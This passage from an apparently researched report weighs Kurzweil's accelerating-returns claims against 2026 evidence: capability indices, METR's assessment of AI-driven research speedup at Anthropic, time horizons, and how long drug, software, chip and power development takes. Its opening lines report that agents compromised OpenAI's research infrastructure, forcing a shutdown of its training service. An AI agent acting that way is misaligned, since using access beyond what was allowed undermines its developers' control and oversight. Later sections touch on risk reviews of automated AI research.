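Agents also created new work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, partly because researchers moved to it from other projects. Neither report subtracts this time from the speedup, though a full account would.

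### Two ways to measure how fast models improve

A single test cannot track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets around this by placing many tests and many models on one scale. It gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best reproduce the published scores:

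Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a describes how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both of their tests.

The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of a model's time horizon, here the length of task it completes at an 80% success rate. By this rule, a steady yearly gain in points means that task length grows exponentially at a constant rate. If the yearly gain keeps rising, doubling times get shorter, which is the faster-than-exponential growth Kurzweil claimed in 2001 for computing.

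OpenAI's figures show only a slight rise in the rate of progress. iXBT reports that the best models gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the index, while Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule, the time horizon would double every 3.7 months at the faster rate, instead of every 4.3. The two rates come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods, so the 17% gap is weak evidence of acceleration.

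Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in material it did not train on. A perplexity of two means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity, which is also the loss that pretraining is designed to reduce. The table converts his figures to perplexity on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

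| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation. But he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

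Pachocki does not credit automation with most of the progress so far, even though he thinks a wave of discoveries by AI in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. This is useful evidence because he expects a great deal from AI research done by AI.

Perplexity leaves out much of what makes recent models better. Learning to reason step by step greatly improved their abilities without reducing perplexity, so models still progressed in the years before 2026 when perplexity was flat. OpenAI also measured perplexity on its own internal code, which other developers cannot use for comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of data.

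### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct attempt to measure the effect of AI on a developer's progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

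The evaluators saw test results for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This is a judgement that combines several kinds of evidence, of which the main public one is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI. METR compared the yearly gain in points before and after October 2025:

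| Comparison | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

Bot Mutiny's summary gives two possible explanations for the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's models give a better measure of progress. Naam favours something like the first explanation and argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

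Unreleased models also matter to the result. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone fit a different history, in which progress jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had raised this possibility in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He warned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training computation.

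METR's access helps with both problems. It had results for three more models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but other inputs could have. Naam cites an analysis by Imas and Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of it came from AI.

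METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The 80% is a share of the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress, not of all its progress. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and models would have improved at a rate of 1.2 without it. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation with METR's lower and upper figures gives about 1.2 and 2.1.

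Staff gave far higher estimates of their own gains. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR found these answers hard to interpret. They can still be consistent with a doubling in the pace of model improvement, because someone who produces twelve times as much code or analysis may still have to wait for experiments and colleagues' decisions. METR also learned in interviews that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

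A doubling would have surprised many specialists. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. When evaluators change their minds after seeing private data, that is some evidence that the data were strong, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR submitted about 100 pages and accepts that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

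Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining the speedup would help other developers go faster and worsen the risks METR worries about. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

The redactions matter most for METR's forecast. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously obstruct progress in the following twelve months, but its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Faster progress also does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because people and new chips still contribute much of that progress.

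In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

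### Time horizons in tests and at work

METR is also the source of the best-known chart of AI progress, which plots the time horizons of successive models. To measure a time horizon, METR first records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original set from 2025, which ran from single steps of software work that take a person a second to research problems that occupy an expert for eight hours. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

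Success rate = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore fails half of the tasks that take a person five hours, though it may need only minutes to attempt each one.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two points imply a β of about 0.58. If the curve also holds for very short tasks, the horizon at 98% success is about 22 seconds.

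METR's first study found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later models improved faster:

| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, two months later | 87 hours (converted from ECI) | 4 hours |

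*Over eight months of progress in two* calculates the 87 hours, without a direct test, by converting the increase in ECI between the last two models into 2.86 doublings and applying them to the earlier model's 12 hours. Direct measurement becomes less precise at these lengths. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's uncertainty range exceeded 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of test data. METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

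Naam argues that such charts badly misrepresent AI's abilities in real research. Using data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's work, he finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Time horizons calculated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI horizon and 41 times as long as the Google one.

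METR had anticipated part of this gap. It times people with general programming skill, while a specialist who knows the project may finish up to ten times as fast. The full factor of ten would still leave a gap of three or four times. Test tasks are also cleaner than real ones because METR needs to score them automatically.

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap keeps growing. With a doubling every 4.3 months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay the trend by less than two years. But he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predict.

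OpenAI's success rates suggest why. The table below shows the results of fitting METR's type of curve to the March and October rates, assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
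| Fitted horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's original trend, but the 80% horizon rose by less than a third over the seven months. Agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones. The 80% values are extrapolated from longer tasks, and a few percentage points either way would change them, though the October value agrees with Naam's estimate.

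Naam is therefore right about reliability, and his figures are a good guide to work that agents must do without supervision, but a poorer guide to how much agents help a researcher who can check the result. An agent that completes half of its three-hour assignments saves a lot of time if its work can be checked quickly, but may save nothing if a failure takes hours to discover. OpenAI's researchers reported both kinds of case. According to TechRadar, agents cut the time to test an experimental tool from several days to one, but work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

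### Research without a clear test of success

Much research, unlike most software tasks, doesn't produce a result that someone can check, and the evidence for automation is weakest there. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents with "shadow evaluations". They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave the same questions to agents. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online.

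The agents had six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of credit for calling AI models. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both without hesitation.

Kirgis and colleagues spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs to find out what went wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human experts later found, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing results. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half the budget for AI calls unspent.

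Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, and they recruited collaborators with other views. Some of those collaborators questioned whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on an early idea. One reader of the study pointed out that failures to manage time and budget may come from the software that directs the model, which developers could improve without a better model.

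These results are consistent with METR's, because a company can improve its models twice as fast with assistants that could not write an acceptable paper alone. METR's estimate concerns progress on well-specified tasks at a company where people choose the directions, while the shadow evaluations tested AI on open-ended questions without people involved. OpenAI's records fit both findings, since its agents increasingly carry out research tasks but do very little of the planning.

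Researchers disagree about how far progress can go on checkable tasks. Kirgis and colleagues expect fast gains in areas such as efficiency, where an agent can measure whether a change worked, but doubt that these gains will lead to explosive progress. METR found no serious obstacle for the coming year. If people still do a fifth of all research work, such as choosing directions and judging results, AI can speed up research at most fivefold, which is still well above what either company has shown so far.

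## Which development cycles can shrink from decades to months

Kurzweil's sixth premise is that faster research shortens development in the wider world. Amdahl's law limits this speedup, as it does for a researcher's working day, because a development cycle takes at least as long as the steps that AI cannot speed up.

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, with four years of desk work and six of clinical trials. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, the desk work takes 0.4 years and the whole programme takes 6.4. Making the desk work a hundred times as fast would save only about four more months.

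Shrinking a 20-year cycle to two months requires speeding up nearly every step. Any steps that keep their old speed must together fit into those two months, which are less than 1% of the original time.

### How firm the minimum is

Better thinking can sometimes reduce the number of slow steps. For example, a machine might need five rounds of development, each with six months of design and twelve months of testing, for a total of seven and a half years. Designing ten times as fast would cut the total to five and a quarter years. If better designs also meant that two rounds were enough, the machine would be ready in about two years, even though each test would still take twelve months.

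Developers can shorten some tests by paying to run them in parallel. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, while ten thousand would take about six and a half weeks.

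Faster design can also increase the number of projects without shortening any of them. A company that designs drugs ten times as fast could start ten times as many programmes, if it could pay for the trials and find the patients, but each would still take 6.4 years.

What limits development varies by field:

| Field | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Finding and checking proofs | People's understanding of the results |
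| Software | Writing code | Review, release and finding users |
| Drugs | Finding and designing molecules | Trials in patients |
| Chips | Circuit design | Building factories and making the chips |
| Power plants | Engineering plans | Permits, construction and grid connections |
| Robots | Control software | Manufacturing and real-world tests |

### Proofs in days

Mathematics has the shortest minimum development cycle because a proof needs no physical experiment and a computer can check it. Mathematicians first have to formalise the proof by rewriting every step in a language such as Lean. Three results from 2026 show how fast this work has become, but two of them mainly formalised proofs that people had already found.

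Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. Anthropic reports that dozens of its Claude agents formalised a simplified version of that proof in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician held a five-year grant for the same task. The agents took about 1/166 of the grant's length, shortening the task from years to days.

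The agents, however, started with Wiles's argument, a large library of formal mathematics, and a platform built for this kind of work. Their first attempts failed when they lost track of the project's state. According to The Next Web, the grant-holder said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to formalise it in 24 days. The project also produced one new result in group theory and found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record.

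The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved it could, 88 hours after the first agents started. Formalising the proof took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

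The question had been open for roughly 90 years, but comparing that with 88 hours exaggerates the speedup, because nobody had worked on it continuously and the agents could use what mathematicians had learned. OpenAI began after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, which may have encouraged it to spend so much. Its staff also moved agents onto Navier–Stokes after a smaller group solved a related problem, and passed useful ideas between groups.

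Checking proofs has also become faster. Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, a reviewer exposed a gap about two months into the checking, and the corrected version appeared almost two years after the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude's help and announced on 20 November 2026. The organisation that develops Lean confirmed the proof the next day, although it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean and no person could read it all.

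Understanding such a proof may take people much longer than checking it. Mathematicians who want to use its ideas elsewhere still have to work out why it works, unless AI systems do that too. Even so, mathematics strongly supports the sixth premise for work that consists entirely of reasoning and has a reliable automatic test.

### More code than finished software

Software has no physical tests to slow it down either, but people still have to review, release and use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared how the two groups' output changed.

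The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from code autocomplete to agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for other developers to review changes before they become part of a project.

| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
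| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between writing code and releasing it. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI output and that human work. If the two have equal weight at a given stage, even unlimited AI output raises what the stage produces by at most 26%.

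Releases rose 30%, but developers also worked on 50% more projects, so a typical project may have taken as long as before.

The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer's team examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The data don't show whether the extra apps were poor or people need more time to find them.

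This is good evidence that faster coding alone does not shorten software development much. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the human share of the work could shrink. For example, review would no longer be an obstacle if people trusted an agent's code without it. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to find customers.

Results depend heavily on which tools and developers a study covers. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' output by only 3.6%.

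### Designing a molecule and testing a drug

The gap between design and testing is clearest in biology. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and code. Biologists usually use specialised models for this, and may have to retrain a model or change its software to switch tasks. With GPT-6, they can change the written instruction instead.

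In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to one of five targets in the body. A specialised model chose the amino acid sequences, and others helped select which candidates to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates tested in the laboratory attached to their target (10.9%), including 18 for one target and only one for another. In another experiment, OpenAI's model redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that attach to their target, and 128 of the 182 designs still attached.

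A hit rate of one in nine is useful when a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates at once. But attaching to a target is an early step. A drug must also reach the right tissue, stay in the body long enough, avoid serious harm and improve the patient's condition.

Clinical trials test drugs in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, phase 2 tests whether the drug works in patients, and phase 3 confirms the result in a large group. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis by Boston Consulting Group, found that molecules discovered with AI passed 80–90% of phase 1 trials but only about 40% of phase 2 trials. ProMarket gives the usual rates as about 50% for phase 1 and about 40% for phase 2.

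These figures suggest that AI is better at designing molecules with suitable chemical properties than at predicting which ones will cure a disease. That prediction requires knowing what causes the disease, since even a well-designed molecule will fail if it targets the wrong cause.

The comparison is more favourable using figures from the data company PitchBook. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, PitchBook puts the industry's average phase 2 success rate at 29%, which would make 40% a clear improvement. But the 40% is based on only ten completed trials by companies built around AI, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

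A higher phase 1 success rate helps even if phase 2 has not improved. At ProMarket's usual rates, one candidate in five gets through both phases. Raising the phase 1 rate to 85% makes it about one in three, so a company needs about three candidates instead of five for each drug that reaches phase 3. That lowers the cost of each success, but each successful drug still spends as many years in trials.

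No drug discovered or designed by AI had received full approval in the United States by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Insilico Medicine's rentosertib was the furthest advanced. Trials still reveal dangers that earlier work missed. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs by computer, stopped developing one of its drugs in August 2025 after it killed two patients.

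Kurzweil forecasts that simulations will supply key evidence on safety and effectiveness by the end of the 2020s. That forecast therefore depends on an ability that has not yet been demonstrated in phase 2 trials. Hassabis's hope of cutting drug discovery to months is much more plausible, because discovery ends before the trials begin.

Trials can sometimes be fast, however. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it on 18 December. The steps after design took eleven months instead of the usual several years. Companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another, governments paid for factories before the results were in, and infection was so common that the trials quickly had enough cases to compare.

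None of those savings required better AI, and they don't carry over to every disease. Testing a drug meant to slow dementia over five years may itself take years. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead, such as a protein in the blood, but the sign can improve without the patient's health improving.

Shortening trials saves a larger share of the total time once design is faster. Halving trial time cuts the original ten-year programme by 30%. After AI has reduced the desk work to 0.4 years, halving trial time cuts the shortened programme by 47%.

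### Chips, power plants and robots

Physical projects have long lead times for several different reasons:

| Project | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona | Start of construction, 2021 | Volume production, late 2024 | About 3½ years |
| Vogtle 3, a nuclear reactor in Georgia | Start of construction, 2013 | Commercial operation, 2023 | About 10 years |
| Typical US power project completed in 2023 | Request for a grid connection | Commercial operation | About 5 years |
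| Google's self-driving car, later Waymo | Start of the project, 2009 | Driverless rides for the general public, 2020 | About 11 years |

AI can shorten the time it takes to design a chip, but the factory then needs several months to make it, because each silicon wafer passes through hundreds of steps in sequence. New manufacturing methods take even longer to develop. Chip makers first used extreme ultraviolet light for mass production in about 2019, after more than two decades of work.

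For power plants, the wait for a grid connection can be longer than construction. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical wait from connection request to operation was less than two years for projects completed in 2008. That wait has since more than doubled, while computers improved enormously. AI could speed up the engineering studies that cause part of the delay, but it cannot by itself get a permit or build a transmission line.

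Robots face a different limit because their software must handle rare real-world events. Simulations help with events that engineers have thought of. For the rest, a developer must build many machines and run them for a long time. Once a large fleet exists, testing speeds up, as in Kalra and Paddock's example.

Physical projects can also be much faster than normal. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got a large data centre in Memphis running in 122 days by spending heavily, using an existing factory building and bringing in mobile gas turbines for temporary power. Builders of a nuclear reactor have fewer such shortcuts.

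### A century of progress in a decade

Dario Amodei makes the best-known optimistic forecast in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts a "compressed 21st century" in which powerful AI brings 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. As the head of Anthropic, he has a commercial interest in the subject, but he takes the obstacles seriously.

Amodei lists several obstacles that intelligence alone cannot simply remove: the speed of experiments, missing data, unpredictable chaotic systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Because of these, he expects progress to be about ten times as fast, not a hundred or a thousand. He also expects the obstacles to weaken over time, because an intelligent system can invent ways around them, such as better laboratory experiments that replace some tests in people.

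In biology, he points to a small number of discoveries that made many others possible, such as CRISPR gene editing and cheap genome sequencing. He thinks talented researchers could have made many of these discoveries years earlier, so a large supply of AI researchers should make similar ones faster. He argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from drugs that barely work, because detecting their small benefits takes large, long studies. The COVID-19 vaccines, which worked well, got through trials quickly.

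That argument is good for drugs with large effects. But AI has to discover such drugs first, and there is little sign yet in the phase 2 results that it does so more often than people do.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought reach a similar number for technology as a whole, arguing that AI could bring a century of progress in less than a decade. They write that the number of human researchers grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI can do a researcher's work, total research effort would therefore rise steeply, even if the growth in AI thinking slowed.

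They expect progress to increase far less than research effort, because returns diminish and some experiments need time and equipment. They also expect progress to be uneven, with the largest gains where researchers can rely on reasoning and simulation. To show what a tenfold speedup would mean, they ask the reader to imagine everything invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving in ten years, while governments made decisions no faster than before. They see slow institutions mainly as a source of danger, because laws could not keep up with the inventions.

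Neither forecast implies that all development cycles will shrink from decades to months. At ten times the speed, a 20-year cycle still takes two years. A tenfold speedup also requires AI to accelerate at least 90% of the work, measured by the time it used to take. In the ten-year drug programme, AI would accelerate a much smaller share unless trials changed too.

### Institutions as the limit

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

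Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how such a delay arose when factories electrified. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and about half in 1920. At first, owners often replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The biggest gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory.

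In medicine, for example, doctors in some health systems spent up to 83% less time writing notes once AI did it for them, according to R&D World's summary of Stanford's AI Index for 2026. Note-taking software fits into an ordinary appointment, but replacing a diagnosis or treatment requires much stronger evidence. Of more than 500 studies of AI in clinical care, only 5% used real clinical data.

Amodei and his critics disagree mainly about how much these limits will ease. Even with better AI, most of the delay will remain if every hospital, regulator and power company must first reorganise itself, but it will shrink if AI can do much of the reorganising or new companies can replace those that refuse to change. The COVID-19 trials and the Memphis data centre show that institutions can move quickly when the stakes are high enough. These are exceptions, however, and development cycles would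 shrink across the whole economy only if that speed became normal.

### What cheap computing is worth

Faster progress in one industry may also matter less and less to everything else. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) republished his 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near*. He had waited six weeks for the book to reach him by sea, as long as his great-grandfather would have, while he could download shelves of other books in minutes. Quiggin argued that people whose lives centre on computers see rapid change everywhere, but that technology outside that narrow sector had slowed drastically.

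Quiggin considers the review's discussion of the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more computing people buy when its price falls, the most relevant part now. If the economy spends 5% of its income on computing and the price halves every 1.7 years, in line with Epoch AI's figures for AI chips, cheaper computing adds about two percentage points to annual economic growth by the usual accounting.

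If the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much each time the price halves, so spending and the contribution to growth stay the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy 41% more each time and spend 29% less. After ten halvings, or 17 years, computing's share of spending falls to about 0.16%, and it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth. Kurzweil's curve could therefore continue while its economic effect faded.

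If the elasticity is above 1, computing takes a growing share of the economy and its effect grows too. This growing share is one of the signs Nordhaus looked for, and he found the change very slow. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose sixteenfold between early 2023 and late 2025, while price-performance rose only about threefold, which suggests an elasticity above 1. But better AI models also gave people new reasons to buy chips, and some of the spending reflects what investors hope to earn later. Demand was clearly strong, but we can't infer from this spending how it will respond to lower prices alone.

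### Whether adoption has become faster

New products take time to spread. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay was roughly four years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

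This supports Kurzweil's claim that adoption has sped up, but the delay has shrunk far more slowly than he suggested. If a 45-year delay halved every decade, it would fall below two years within half a century. If it shrank by four years per decade instead, it would still be about 25 years after the same period.

Even the slower trend may overstate how quickly adoption delays have shrunk. The data end in 2003, so the average delay for a technology invented in 1983 leaves out any country that took more than 20 years to adopt it.

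A technology can also arrive in a country without being widely used. Comin and Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they first adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own, so it avoids much of the wait for new infrastructure, which was one of the main causes of delay for railways and electricity. Robots, reactors and new medicines can't spread this way, because someone must still build each machine or treat each patient.

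## What the model implies for AI timelines and takeoff speed

Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive around 2045. In the Turing test, judges exchange text messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. He bases both dates on a forecast of how much computing power money will buy, but both also depend on other assumptions.

### From hardware to 2029 and 2045

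AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how the 2005 book arrives at 2045:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
3. The world will by then spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. One year's new machines will therefore match all human brains.
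4. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. One year's new machines will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil places the Singularity in the mid-2040s because he thinks the change in the early 2030s will not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the threshold should be machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. That threshold might set a latest date, since something disruptive should have happened by then, but it gives no reason to rule out a much earlier one.

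The calculation also requires hardware to improve much faster than it has. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 takes 30 doublings, or one every six months for about fifteen years. At the sixteen-month doubling time in Kurzweil's 2024 book, they would take 40 years. His later figures imply that $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023. If it then doubled every sixteen months, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ in about 2033, as Kurzweil expected in his 2005 book, but 10²⁶ only in about 2073.

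Each tenfold increase in spending could bring the date forward by about four and a half years. But $1 trillion is already close to 1% of the world economy's yearly output, so higher spending alone could bring the date forward by only about nine years unless the economy grew enormously.

Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in 2024 that the world had kept to the schedule. By then he described 2045 as the time when people will have connected their brains to computers and multiplied their intelligence millions of times, which is a lower target than his earlier one. By his 2001 estimate of the brain's capacity, $1,000 would buy a million brains' worth of computing in about 2057.

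The 2029 date depends more on software. Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of one brain by around 2023, which left about six years for programmers to work out how to use it. He thought they would copy the brain's methods. According to AI Impacts, he argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data they produced were doubling every year, and that working models of brain regions followed soon after. In his 2001 essay, he forecast that robots the size of blood cells would be scanning brains from inside their capillaries by 2030.

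AI Impacts points out that this argument makes software progress sound fast without estimating how many years it will take. It gives no reason to expect the brain to be understood by 2029 rather than by 2019 or 2059.

The price of computing doesn't determine the date either, because the date also depends on how much a developer spends. A company that spends $1 billion on chips gets a million times as much computing as someone who spends $1,000. That equals 20 doublings in computing per dollar, or about 27 years of progress at sixteen months per doubling. The 2029 forecast could therefore come true even though the price forecast behind it failed and developers built the software by a different method.

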